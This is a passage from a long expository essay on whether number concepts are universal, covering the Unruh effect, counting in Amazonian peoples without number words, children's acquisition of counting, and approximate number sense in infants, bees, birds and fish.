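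His pictures don't require this conclusion. An observer can ignore the automaton's 11 structures, but the rule and the starting row hold them together whether or not anyone is looking. An observer who wanted to predict the next hundred rows would have good reason to keep track of them. Wolfram allows that aliens who reached us in a starship would have to see the universe somewhat as we do, and that this might make numbers inevitable for them. That sounds like claim (d), that only similar minds converge.

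### Particles that are there for one observer and not for another

Atiyah's ocean seems continuous only to something large. Water pressure comes from the impacts of an enormous number of molecules, and a small enough creature would feel them one by one. Greg Keaton's letter to Physics Today, *Science is indeed special* (2017), imagines such creatures, which can see single photons (particles of light) and feel single atoms. They experience the world as sudden jumps, with nothing gradual or smooth, and even time seems to them to lurch forward. Counting would presumably come easily to them, while smooth quantities such as pressure would be difficult to grasp.

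If the world supplies a unit of its own, particles are the best candidate. Sheep vary, but every electron is exactly like every other apart from its position, momentum and direction of spin. Electrons are so alike that they have a number but no separate identities. A helium atom has two, but there is no fact about which is which. Counting doesn't require separate identities, since the shepherd could count sheep with pebbles without recording which sheep was which.

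In quantum field theory, the most accurate theory of particles, the number of particles can depend on how the observer is moving. The theory treats a particle as an excitation of a field that extends through all of space. To count particles, physicists divide the field into modes, which are patterns that each vibrate at a definite frequency, and then count the units of energy in each mode. But frequency depends on how time is measured, and a steadily accelerating observer measures time differently from one moving at constant velocity. The two observers therefore divide the same field into different modes and count different numbers of particles, as Crispino, Higuchi and Matsas explain in *The Unruh effect and its applications* (2007).

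The result is the Unruh effect, which William Unruh described in 1976. Where an inertial observer finds no particles at all, an accelerating one finds a warm bath of them, with the temperature

*T* = *ħa* / (2π*ck*_B)

Here *a* is the acceleration, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, *c* is the speed of light and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The average number of particles in a mode of energy *E* is 1/(e^(*E*/*k*_B*T*) − 1), so this number is zero only if the acceleration is zero. In a rocket accelerating at 9.8 metres per second squared, which would feel like standing on Earth, the temperature would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin. A temperature of one kelvin would require about 25 billion billion times that acceleration.

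The observers agree on everything they can measure. Crispino and colleagues show that both calculate the same rate of clicks for a particle detector on the rocket. The accelerating observer says that the detector clicked because it absorbed a particle from the warm bath. The inertial observer, for whom there was no particle to absorb, says that the detector emitted one.

Physicists and philosophers disagree about what to make of this. *There are no particles, there are only fields* (2012) argues that particles can't be the basic reality if one observer finds them in a region where another finds none, while both experience the same field. *Quantum mechanics*, an article on myths and facts about the theory, raises the question of which way of counting is right. It objects that an observer-dependent number of particles doesn't fit the demands of relativity.

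If both counts are legitimate, Frege's account of number can accommodate them, since each observer counts what falls under a different concept of a particle. A mathematical rule converts one description into the other, as with Putnam's three and seven objects. But Putnam's characters chose how to use the word "object", whereas here the difference comes from how the observers move. The best candidate for a unit that the world supplies by itself therefore depends partly on the observer. Both observers still count particles in whole numbers, though, and they agree on how many times the detector clicked.

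A sheep is more like the detector than like the particles in the bath. Its presence in the fold is a local fact, like a click, so observers in different states of motion agree on it, and a sheepdog accelerating across the field would find as many sheep as the shepherd at the gate. The bath could not add a sheep to the flock either. *Massive Unruh particles cannot be directly observed* (2017) argues that the physically relevant number is how many particles an accelerating observer would detect in a finite volume, rather than in the whole of space. It concludes that particles with mass, which sheep are made of, cannot be directly observed in the bath. Light in the bath would be no easier to notice, because at 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin its typical wavelength would be several light years.

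## Exact counting: matching, number words and people without them

A shepherd can check that his flock is complete by matching each sheep with a pebble from a bucket, but he can't easily tell anyone how many sheep he has. He could carry the bucket to a buyer in the next valley, who could match the pebbles with coins, but a number word would convey the same quantity without the pebbles. Many people have lived among sheep, nuts or fish without having such words, and psychologists have studied a few of these communities to find out how well people can grasp exact quantities without them.

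### How counting works

In 1978 the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out the principles that people follow when they count. Three of them concern the procedure:

- Give each item exactly one number word.
- Use the words in the same order every time.
- Take the last word as the number of the whole collection. Psychologists call this the cardinal principle.

The other two are that one can count things of any kind, and that one can begin with any item.

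Number words need no meaning of their own, so "eeny, meeny, miny, moe" would work for counting up to four. The essay *Where numbers come from* explains number words as a reference set, a standard collection that people carry in their heads and match with other things. A shepherd who reaches "eleven" has paired his sheep with the words from "one" to "eleven". He has to remember only the last word, because the fixed order lets him rebuild the rest. He could also match the sheep with notches on a bone, but he would have to keep the bone.

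Counting therefore depends on one-to-one matching. Hume's principle, named after the philosopher David Hume, is that two collections are equal in number if and only if we can pair their members with none left over. Suppose the shepherd counts his sheep and reaches "five", while his daughter, in the house, counts loaves and also reaches "five". We can pair the sheep he called "one" with the loaf she called "one", and so on up to "five", so the sheep and the loaves are equal in number, although nobody has brought them together.

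The successor rule is that every whole number is followed by another that is greater by one. If a lamb is born after the count, the shepherd can go on to "six" without recounting. If S(*n*) is the number after *n*, then 1 = S(0), 2 = S(S(0)), 3 = S(S(S(0))) and so on without end. Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, explain that mathematicians can build arithmetic from either starting point. Dedekind and Peano used axioms that include the successor rule, while Frege used Hume's principle together with a logic that can generalise about concepts.

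A person can follow the counting procedure without understanding either principle. Someone who has memorised 20 number words can count 20 sheep correctly and still not know that the numbers continue.

### Matching without number words

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers who live along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon. In Peter Gordon's *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), seven Pirahã adults took a series of tests, though most of the data came from four men. Gordon laid out batteries or nuts on his side of a stick, and the participant tried to match the number with batteries on the other side. When Gordon arranged the objects in a simple line, people were right about 75% of the time, even with the largest sets. When he turned the line by 90 degrees or showed the objects for only a second, accuracy dropped steeply as the sets grew.

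One of Gordon's tests resembled the shepherd's evening problem. He let people look at some nuts, put the nuts in a can and took them out one by one, asking each time whether any were left. People made mistakes even with very small numbers. In another test he hid a sweet in a box with a few fish drawn on the lid, then offered that box alongside another whose lid had one more or one fewer fish. People seldom did better than chance, even at telling three fish from four.

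Gordon's participants gave answers in the matching tasks that were close to the right number on average, so they weren't guessing wildly. But Gordon concluded that speakers of a language without a counting system could not represent even four or five exactly. He considered this a rare case of strong linguistic determinism, in which a language prevents its speakers from having certain thoughts.

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, first tested what the Pirahã's number words mean. Gordon had translated *hói* as "one", but noted that it could also mean "small". When the researchers added spools of thread one at a time, all six speakers called a single spool *hói*. When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used the same word for as many as six spools. The word probably means something like "few" or "fewer", in which case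 the Pirahã have no word even for exactly one.

The researchers then asked 14 adults to match spools with a line of balloons. Nine of the 14 also did the last task.

| What the experimenter did with the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| Put them in an even line, parallel to the balloons | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| Put them in a line with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| Put them in a line stretching away from the participant | 24 of 56 (43%) |
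| Put them in a line, then hid them | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Dropped them one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 (33%) |

A person can succeed at the first task by putting one balloon next to each spool, without knowing how many there are, but must understand that one balloon too many makes the answer wrong. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understood exact equality and lacked only a tool for remembering exact numbers when they could no longer see the objects side by side. The researchers suspected that Gordon's participants had done worse because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface.

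In a later retest, however, Pirahã speakers could not consistently match more than three items, even with everything in view. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares the three studies, treats the Pirahã as a clear example of language improving people's ability to recognise exact quantities above three. Frank and colleagues' successful results came from a single village, so they are weaker evidence than the scores alone suggest.

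Their explanation of the failures has better support. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, found that English speakers performed like the Pirahã on matching tasks when they were unable to count. They needed number words during the task, because a lifetime of using them had apparently not changed how they perceived eight objects.

A people can also have some number words and still not count with them. The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have words for one to five. *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (Pica, Lemer and colleagues, 2004) reports tests of 55 Mundurukú speakers and 10 French speakers. The Mundurukú speakers used their word for five, which also means "a handful", for anything from five to nine dots. When there were exactly five dots, they used it only 28% of the time.

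The researchers also took some dots away from a set of one to eight and asked whether none, one or two were left. The Mundurukú were nearly always right when the set began with fewer than four dots. When it began with eight, they were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. The French speakers had little trouble at any size. Yet the Mundurukú could compare the approximate sizes of large collections almost as well as the French speakers. Some could also count slowly by pairing items with their fingers and toes, but rarely did. Pica and colleagues suggest that the Mundurukú lack a counting routine, since having names for numbers up to five had not led them to use those names exactly.

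### Words or way of life

The Pirahã don't use money or units of measurement, so perhaps they do badly because they have little use for exact numbers. To separate the effects of language from those of way of life, researchers needed people who have no number words but live in a society that uses numbers.

In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied homesigners in Nicaragua, deaf adults who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their own gestures. According to Gizmodo's *Without language numbers make no sense*, the four adults in the study held jobs and used money. The researchers asked them to retell picture stories in which numbers mattered, including one about ten sheep in a pen. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) report that homesigners held up exactly the right number of fingers for one, two or three things, but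 only approximately the right number for more.

The homesigners had ten fingers and dealt daily with people who count, yet they did not develop exact large numbers. But they had grown up without a full language, not just without number words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, published in October 2025, reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who gained access to a language late had more trouble even with sets of one to three. Most researchers had assumed that people track such small sets without language. Homesigning adults do well with small sets, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Still, the lack of number words may not be the only cause of the homesigners' difficulty with large numbers.

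A comparison within one culture avoids some of these problems. Among the Tsimane', farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon, some adults know many more number words than others. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 of them in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*, half could count to between 6 and 20, and half past 40. Participants matched a line of pebbles with a second line, either parallel to the first or at a right angle to it. The researchers added pebbles after correct answers and removed some after errors.

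The high counters made no mistakes with parallel lines, while the low counters were right 70% of the time when there were more than five pebbles. With lines at right angles, the high counters became less accurate after 28 pebbles and the low counters somewhere between 7 and 11. Pitt and colleagues estimated the point at which each person switched from exact matching to approximation, and it was at or below the highest number that person could count to.

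A talent for exact quantities might help someone both learn more number words and match pebbles better, so the two could be correlated without the words being the cause. But talent alone wouldn't explain why people's exact matching stopped at or before the end of their own count list. The low counters' errors with parallel lines are more puzzling, because the task required no memory and they could have put one pebble beside each pebble, as the Pirahã did successfully with balloons in 2008.

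In the newest study, *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (April 2026), da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues described the Awetý, a community of about 365 people in Brazil. An earlier account credited their language with five or ten number terms, but the researchers found 20, built from hands and feet. The expression for five means roughly "hand together is complete", the one for seven refers to a pair that has crossed over to the other hand, and the one for 20 says "our feet are complete". All the Awetý speakers they asked to count reached 20 without hesitation and said it was impossible to go further in Awetý.

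Twelve Awetý speakers matched collections of up to 20 wooden blocks. They were right 96.7% of the time when the blocks were in a line and the numbers came in ascending order, and 94.6% when the blocks were scattered. They also listened to up to 20 knocks and then laid out a block for each, and were right 87.5% of the time when the numbers came in random order. The Pirahã strategy of putting one object beside another would not work on that task, because the knocks end before the participant starts to answer. Twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese did slightly better, but the difference was not reliable. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues did not test numbers above 20, the limit of the Awetý number words. Some of the participants also knew Portuguese numbers, so the Awetý words may not fully explain their accuracy.

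Tools other than words also work. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* discusses a study of Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for high exact numbers. On tasks that required exact number, they did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Melbourne children relied on language, while the others mostly remembered where things had been. An arrangement in space can record a small collection, as words can. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that an abacus can represent enormous numbers without any words. So people seem to need a way to keep one-to-one matches after the objects are gone, and number words are the most portable one.

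### Where exact number comes from

Everyone in the dispute over origins accepts that people learn number words from others. They disagree about what a child brings to the learning.

Alan Leslie, Gelman and Gallistel argue that children are born with a concept of one and a version of the successor rule, which produces each number by adding one to the previous number. On this view, children learning to count are attaching words to numbers their minds can already generate. *One-to-one correspondence without language* describes a related claim by Gelman and Gallistel about an accumulator, a proposed brain mechanism that keeps a running total without words. They say that one-to-one correspondence is built into the accumulator, as it is when a shepherd drops one pebble for each sheep.

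Their best argument is that the alternatives don't seem to explain how people learn that every number has an exact successor. People can't learn this just by perceiving small sets exactly and large sets approximately, and no child has ever observed an endless series. The visible matching in the 2008 Pirahã study also fits this view, because it suggests that people can understand exact equality before they have words for it.

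Susan Carey proposes instead that children construct exact number out of the count list. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* summarizes her proposal. Children first learn the number words as a meaningless series, like a nursery rhyme. They then connect the first few words with collections small enough to take in at a glance. Eventually they notice that each next word goes with one more item, and they extend the pattern to the rest of the list.

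The order in which children learn is the strongest evidence for this. According to Carey and Barner, middle-class American children can recite the words up to about "ten" soon after they turn two. If someone asks such a child for three toy fish, she may hand over a random number. She first learns to give one fish correctly, then two some months later, then three and sometimes four. She doesn't start counting to produce any number in her list until she is three and a half or four years old. If the successor rule were inborn, it would be odd for her to take so long to discover that it applied to words she already knew.

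Even then, she doesn't seem to fully understand what she is doing. About half of the children who have recently learned to count can't say that adding one item to a set of four makes five. In an experiment by Frydman and Bryant that Carey and Barner describe, children shared 15 sweets equally among three recipients and counted one share. Four-year-olds could not then say how many sweets the other recipients had, though most five-year-olds could. The younger children had used one-to-one matching to make the shares equal but didn't connect it with number words. Sarnecka and Wright (2013) found that children understood either both the cardinal principle and exact equality for five and six, or neither.

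Someone who believes in inborn principles can reply that a child might understand exact equality for a year or two before she realises that "six" has anything to do with it. To test this, researchers have to avoid number words. In one experiment, children aged 32 to 36 months, who had no words for exact numbers beyond four, used one-to-one cues to keep track of a set of five or six puppets. They succeeded while the puppets stayed the same, but not when the experimenter added one, removed one or swapped one for another. They may have been tracking particular puppets rather than their number, so both sides can find some support in the result.

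The other common objection to Carey is that a child can't tell from a list how it continues. The hours on a clock go up by one until they reach twelve, then return to one, and a child who had learned the words up to "twelve" might expect numbers to start again too. Carey and Barner answer that children don't work out the endless series at once. They show signs of understanding it at about five and a half, a year or two after they learn to count properly. Learning the grammar of longer number words may help them, since anyone who can get from "twenty-five" to "twenty-six" can apply the same pattern further on.

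Evidence from the Tsimane' supports this answer. In *Procedures and principles of number*, Pitt, Schneider and colleagues found that some Tsimane' who could count fully had not grasped the successor rule. How high people could count best predicted whether they understood the rule, while age and schooling did not predict it. Le (2025) found a similar gap in children aged two to five. Many of those who could count large sets gave equal sets the same number word, but they often also did so when one set had an extra item. If children were born with a grasp of exact equality, those who can count would be unlikely to make that mistake.

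Stanislas Dehaene, one of the researchers in the Mundurukú study, now favours a different inborn basis. In *Origins of numbers* (2025), he, Sablé-Meyer and Ciccione propose that humans have an inner language for both geometry and arithmetic. It can repeat an item, join items together and put one pattern inside another. A mind with these operations could think of twelve as three groups of four without passing through eleven first. Spoken numbers work similarly. *The Faculty of Language Integrates the Two Core Systems of Number* points out that no language expresses 15 by saying "one" 15 times. The successor rule still has a place in such theories. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (2025) models how often people use different numbers, and adding one is the easiest operation available in that model.

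Other researchers think that all of these accounts focus too much on what happens inside the head. Overmann (2024), in *Strange and Wonderful*, argues that people came to think about numbers as they do by using fingers, tallies, clay tokens and written signs. In ancient Mesopotamia, people represented 14 with one token for ten and four tokens for one, and later pressed or wrote the same combination on clay. Someone who rearranges 14 tokens into two groups of seven can no longer see the original arrangement, but a written table let a scribe see many such relations at once. Even so, Mesopotamian scribes took more than a thousand years after the invention of writing to develop a system for calculating with numbers apart from particular goods, such as containers of grain.

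The history of number words also suggests that exact counting depends on tools. Many languages without a counting system have number words up to about three or four. Carey and Barner argue that people went further by tallying with fingers, toes, stones or beads. In some dialects of Hup, an Amazonian language, the word for five translates as "one-hand". The Awetý have no words for weeks or months and don't count time with numbers, but researchers have recorded them using a knotted string to estimate how long a fishing trip will take.

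A tool can't be the whole explanation, because a notched bone is useless to a creature that doesn't understand that each notch stands for one thing. *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* discusses two chimpanzees, Ai and Sheba, and a grey parrot, Alex, who learned to use symbols for exact numbers, none higher than nine. No animal is known to have invented such symbols. Humans evidently bring something extra, which might be either an inborn successor rule or a more general ability to pair things and follow a procedure. Children's slow progress makes the general ability more likely. That ability would also explain why a community of capable adults can do without exact numbers.

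### A missing concept and a different one

If the Pirahã have no exact number for nine objects, then claim (b), that every intelligence has the concept, is false for exact numbers above about four. The Pirahã hunt, build huts and make bows, so they are clearly intelligent. They also pose a problem for claim (c), that every sufficiently capable mind acquires the concept, because they are as capable as other humans. Lack of exposure can explain why tropical islanders have no concept of snow, but the Pirahã live among plenty of countable things. A defender of (c) would have to say that a capable mind acquires exact number once it has a use for exact totals.

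*Making up numbers in Pano languages*, an October 2025 study of a family of Amazonian languages, provides some evidence for this version. It reports that most of the languages have well-established words only for "one" and "two". As economic pressure and contact with outsiders increased, speakers borrowed Spanish numerals and made up new expressions.

Lacking a concept is different from having a rival one. To express seven, an Awetý speaker says that a pair has crossed over to the other hand, while an English speaker says "seven". If both count the same pebbles, though, each will reach an expression that applies only to collections matching those pebbles one-to-one. By Hume's principle, such collections have the same number, so the two expressions agree. If someone adds a pebble, each speaker will move to the next expression, and those will also agree. The Mundurukú word for five is not an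 exception, because people who use it for anything from five to nine dots are expressing a rough quantity, not a different exact five.

Overmann stresses how much local tools shape number systems, but she agrees that everyone who investigates numbers discovers the same facts about them, such as which ones are prime. Societies differ in how far their lists of numbers go and in whether they group by tens or sixties. Among the peoples in these studies who have an exact seven, adding one always makes eight.

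Some of this agreement is due to copying. A Pano speaker who borrows a Spanish numeral has not discovered it independently. The Awetý may not have developed their system alone either, because the neighbouring Kamaiurá also have number words up to 20. Body tallies in distant parts of the world are better evidence of convergence, because people probably invented some of them independently. But all of those people had fingers. Hands can't be enough, since the homesigners had them too and did not develop exact counting. Nobody has been able to test whether a mind without hands would find another collection to match things with.

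## Approximate number in infants and animals

The Mundurukú, who have no counting routine, can still judge which of two large collections is bigger almost as well as French speakers. Many psychologists credit this to an approximate number system, a brain mechanism that estimates how many things are present, called their numerosity, without counting them. If infants and animals perceive numerosity too, this rough sense of number may be a better candidate than exact counting for a concept that many kinds of mind would inevitably develop from experience of the world.

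### Weber's law

Most people can see at a glance that 16 sheep are more than 8, but not that 64 sheep are more than 56, although the difference is eight both times. Telling 32 from 64 is about as easy as telling 8 from 16. This is Weber's law, the rule that how well we can tell two magnitudes apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. It also holds for brightness and loudness.

A common model explains the law by assuming that estimates vary from one look to the next, and vary more for larger collections. If there are *n* sheep, the estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of *w* × *n*. The constant *w* is the observer's Weber fraction. The probability of correctly picking the larger of two collections, *a* and *b*, is then

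*P* = Φ(|*a* − *b*| / (*w*√(*a*² + *b*²)))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. Multiplying *a* and *b* by four multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by four, so 32 versus 64 gives the same result as 8 versus 16. An observer with *w* = 0.15 would be right 99.9% of the time on either pair, but only 71% of the time on 8 versus 9. On 36 versus 37, the figure would be 55%, which is little better than guessing and no substitute for a bucket of pebbles.

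To measure someone's Weber fraction (*w*), researchers show the person many pairs of dot patterns, too briefly for counting, and record how often the person picks the pattern with more dots at each ratio. They then find the value of *w* that best fits the results. Infants can't say which pattern has more dots, so researchers usually look for the ratio closest to 1 at which a group of infants still notices a change in number.

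### What infants notice

Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, relied on babies' tendency to look longer at something new. They showed 16 six-month-olds a series of pictures, with 8 dots for half the babies and 16 for the others, until the babies lost interest. Then they alternated pictures of 8 and 16 dots. Twelve of the babies looked longer at the new number, and the average was 6.2 seconds for the new number and 4.7 for the old one. Another 16 babies took the same test with 8 and 12 dots and looked about equally long at both.

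The ability to tell numbers apart becomes more precise with age. Wang and Feigenson (2020) tested 128 four-month-olds, who noticed a fourfold change in number but were less precise than six-month-olds in earlier studies. In *Number discrimination in 10-month-old infants* (2007), Xu and Arriaga found that ten-month-olds could tell 8 from 12 but not 8 from 10. According to Hyde and Spelke (2010), preschool children can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 3:4, and adults can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 7:8.

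Very small collections don't follow this pattern. In a 1980 experiment by Starkey and Cooper that Xu and Spelke discuss, infants could tell two dots from three but not four from six, although the ratio is the same. Many researchers therefore think a separate system tracks individual objects, up to about three at a time in infants and four in adults. This system is exact, but it may represent a pair only as "an object and another object", without any concept of two. Wagner and Carey proposed such a tracking system to explain why children count the pieces of a broken fork.

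When infants track individual objects, they may pay more attention to what the objects look like than to how many there are. In *Number Versus Contour Length in Infants’ Discrimination of Small Visual Sets*, Clearfield and Mix (1999) showed two or three black squares to 16 infants aged six to eight months. The infants noticed when the total length of the squares' edges changed, but not when the number of squares did. Hyde and Spelke note that six-month-olds also typically fail to tell one object from two under the strict controls that researchers use for large numbers. Xu and Spelke suggest that infants attend to a collection as a whole only when it has too many members to track.

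The youngest participants in this research were two days old on average. In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) played syllables to newborns, repeating each syllable 4 times in a row for some babies and 12 times for others. After two minutes, the babies saw pictures of 4 or 12 shapes while the sounds continued. Fifteen of 16 babies looked longer at the picture whose number matched the sounds. The result was the same with 6 and 18. With 4 and 8, only 11 of 16 looked longer at the matching picture, which could easily have been chance.

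The results exclude fifty other newborns who started the experiment, mostly because they fussed or fell asleep. Experiments on older infants have had inconsistent results. Early ones found that infants looked longer at displays where the number of objects matched the number of sounds they heard, while later ones found no preference or the opposite one. Izard and colleagues suggest that newborns do better because they are less sensitive to the particular look and sound of things, but it would still be strange for an ability to be obvious at two days old and hard to detect months later.

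Smyth and Ansari (2020), in *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?*, tested whether the published results could all be due to chance. If an effect is real, a larger share of the statistically significant results should be very strong than if they were due to chance. The studies passed this test for small numbers, large numbers and matching across the senses, but the evidence for large numbers was weaker and came from studies with less statistical power. Smyth and Ansari called for larger replications, which the newborn study especially needs.

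### Number or area

More dots usually cover more area, so a baby who notices a change from 8 dots to 16 may be noticing the change in area rather than number. In the first series of pictures, Xu and Spelke made the dots in the 8-dot pictures larger, so that their total area matched that of the 16-dot pictures. In the test pictures, all the dots were the same size. The babies therefore couldn't use a change in area to tell which number was new.

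The dots' total edge length could explain the babies' response to the new number. Xu and Spelke wrote that they had equated this as well, but the dot sizes they report rule that out. In the displays the babies saw first, 8 dots with an average diameter of 1.83 cm had a total edge length of 46 cm, while 16 dots averaging 1.30 cm had 65 cm. In the test, the totals were 38 cm for 8 dots and 75 cm for 16. Whichever number the babies had seen first, edge length changed much more when the test showed the new number than when it showed the old one.

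Leibovich, Katzin and colleagues (2017), in *From “sense of number” to “sense of magnitude”*, argue that nobody can make two collections that differ in number alone. Holding one property constant leaves others as clues. For example, doubling the number of round dots while keeping their total area the same increases their total edge length by about 41%. Some researchers vary which property they hold constant from trial to trial, but people could switch clues too. In one such experiment, adults underestimated the number of large items and overestimated the number of small ones.

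Researchers have also tested whether number or area distracts people more, with conflicting results. One group found that number interfered more with judgments of area than area did with judgments of number, and another concluded the reverse. Leibovich and colleagues propose that people are born with a sense of magnitude, which they use to compare continuous quantities such as area and density, and may acquire a sense of number later with the help of language and other general abilities.

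Several psychologists replied that this goes too far. *Magnitude rather than number* (2017) objects that Leibovich and colleagues don't have enough evidence to overturn decades of work. In *Spontaneous perception of numerosity in pre-school children* (2019), Anobile, Guerrini and colleagues found that young children chose by number, rather than area or density, without being told to. That is evidence against the idea that area comes more naturally, although preschoolers have already had some practice with number words.

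Using area and density as clues is also compatible with perceiving number. We judge a tree's distance partly from how large it looks, but we still perceive its distance. In their commentary *From ‘sense of number’ to ‘sense of magnitude’*, Kramer and Bressan (2017) agree with Leibovich and colleagues that people rely on continuous magnitudes, but point out that no single magnitude, including area or density, is a reliable guide to number. A brain that combines several unreliable clues into an estimate that follows number fairly well is, in effect, detecting number.

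The best reason to think that some minds represent number is that it can stay the same when everything else about a collection changes. Four knocks have no area and four dots in a picture have no duration, so a mind that matches them needs some summary that applies to both sounds in sequence and objects in space. Number is the obvious one. In monkeys, some neurons respond to a particular number whether the items appear together or one after another, and researchers have also reported neurons that respond to number in both sight and hearing, according to *A generalized sense of number* (2014).

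Area cannot easily explain the newborns' success, for the same reason. Izard and colleagues made the sequences of 4 and 12 syllables last equally long, so the babies could not rely on duration. But each syllable in the sequences of 12 had to be shorter, and the pictures of 12 shapes had more in them. A sceptic could suggest that the babies matched faster sounds with fuller pictures.

Infants can also respond to the number of groups when the total number of objects doesn't change. In an experiment by Wynn and Bloom that Xu and Spelke describe, infants first watched either two or four groups of three moving objects. They then saw two groups of four and four groups of two. Both displays contained eight objects, but the infants told them apart. They apparently treated each group as a unit, as someone does when counting packs of cards instead of individual cards.

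### Honeybees

Honeybees have shown similar abilities. Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009), in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, trained bees to look at a pattern, fly into a Y-shaped maze and choose the arm marked with the same number of items. Bees that had learned this with two and three items could also distinguish three from four without further training, but they could not distinguish four from five, five from six, or four from six.

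The review *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* describes the controls in this work. The bees still chose correctly when the experimenters rearranged the dots or replaced them with yellow stars. They were right about 80% of the time when they had to match blue dots with yellow lemons. Equating the dots' total area and edge length made no difference. But the bees did no better than chance when they had to match a sample of four dots. Like the infants in 1980, they managed two versus three but not four versus six, so they may have been tracking individual items rather than estimating number.

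Other bees ignored number when they could use other visual cues. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, trained ten honeybees to find sugar at displays with more shapes and ten to find it at displays with fewer. Wrong choices led to bitter quinine. With new shapes, the bees chose correctly 71% of the time. The researchers then offered a choice between three shapes and two, but the two had longer edges and spread over a larger region. Only 37% of choices were correct by number. When both displays had two shapes, the bees still favoured the one whose edges and spread matched their training.

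MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model with nine simulated neurons that used only spatial frequency (roughly, how often light and dark alternate across a picture). The model reproduced earlier results that other researchers had taken as evidence that bees use number, including the finding that bees that had learned to choose fewer shapes preferred an empty display.

Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), who defend the view that bees perceive number, argue in reply in *Stimuli that fit* that earlier analyses left out the low spatial frequencies bees depend on. When they recalculated the frequencies for a bee's eyesight, spatial frequency no longer explained the bees' choices. In Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, Zanon says the remaining explanation is sensitivity to number.

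This is a good answer to the nine-neuron model, but it doesn't explain why MaBouDi's bees flew to two shapes when they should have chosen three. Those displays differed in edge length and spread as well as spatial frequency. Gross's bees succeeded even though they couldn't rely on edge length or area. Perhaps bees can use number up to three or four, but prefer an easier clue when they have one.

### Crows, chicks and fish

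The evidence from crows includes recordings of single neurons. Crows, monkeys and humans all have neurons that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots and less strongly to neighbouring numbers (*Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, 2020). Neurons that prefer larger numbers are less selective, as Weber's law predicts. Kirschhock and Nieder trained crows to look at a display and then peck the number of times it indicated (*Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow*, 2022). While a crow was preparing to peck, the activity of its neurons predicted whether it would mistakenly plan too many pecks or too few. Total area poorly explains this behaviour, because the crow has to turn what it saw into a number of actions.

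Researchers can test newly hatched chicks without teaching them a task. A chick becomes attached to objects it sees soon after hatching and prefers to stay near them, as it would with its mother, so researchers can raise chicks with a set of objects and later see which set they approach. *Origins of Knowledge* (2015) treats the results as a parallel to those from human newborns. It adds that researchers can control almost everything a chick has experienced, whereas they can hardly ever establish whether a human ability is unlearned.

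*Response* (2016) replies to critics of an experiment in which chicks associated smaller numbers with the left side. The researchers agree that animals estimate number from sensory clues. They think the brain combines these clues into an abstract measure of magnitude, and that number is part of a more general system for quantity. Leibovich and colleagues describe a related suggestion by Jessica Cantlon and others that a mechanism for judging something like size could have been taken over for judging number.

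Comparing numbers is useful to fish in everyday life because joining the larger of two shoals lowers their risk of being eaten. *The Sense of Number in Fish* (2021) reports that fish, like humans, discriminate number according to Weber's law. But a larger shoal also fills more of a fish's view, so the choice of shoal alone can't show that the fish responds to number.

### Inherited or evolved separately

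Humans, crows, chicks and fish are all vertebrates, so they may have inherited the ability to estimate number from a common ancestor. If so, they count as one example instead of four, and their variety is not evidence of convergence. *Numerosity as a visual property* (2023) notes that newly hatched chicks have neurons that respond to particular numbers, and that this may be an inborn feature of the vertebrate brain.

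*Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* (2020) points out that the endbrains of birds and primates have evolved separately for more than 320 million years. Number neurons in monkeys lie in the six-layered cortex, while those in crows lie in a region with a very different structure. So even if the ability is old, the two lineages probably developed some of the neural machinery for it independently. This is a weaker kind of convergence, because both may have been improving an ability they already had.

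Perception of many quantities besides number follows Weber's law, so finding that two animals follow it for number doesn't help to decide whether they inherited a number system from the same ancestor. It also doesn't prove that they perceive number, because an animal that compared areas would show the same pattern.

Bees would provide the best evidence of convergence, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than half a billion years ago and their brains are tiny and organised quite differently. But their sense of number is also among the most disputed. For *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* (2022), researchers trained bees to find sugar at a particular number of shapes over 30 visits, then let them choose between two identical displays, one on the left and one on the right. Like chicks, the bees associated smaller numbers with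 the left. Nothing in the world requires small numbers to be on the left, so this resemblance may have more to do with how brains are built than with number.

### Whether approximate number is number

The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez accepts that infants and animals can tell quantities apart, but denies that this ability involves number. In *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017), he argues that a number such as seven is exact and abstract, can indicate both a quantity and a position in a sequence, has definite relations to other numbers, can be combined with them, and has a symbol. An animal's estimate has few of these properties. Núñez proposes calling such abilities "quantical" and reserving "numerical" for exact, symbolic ones.

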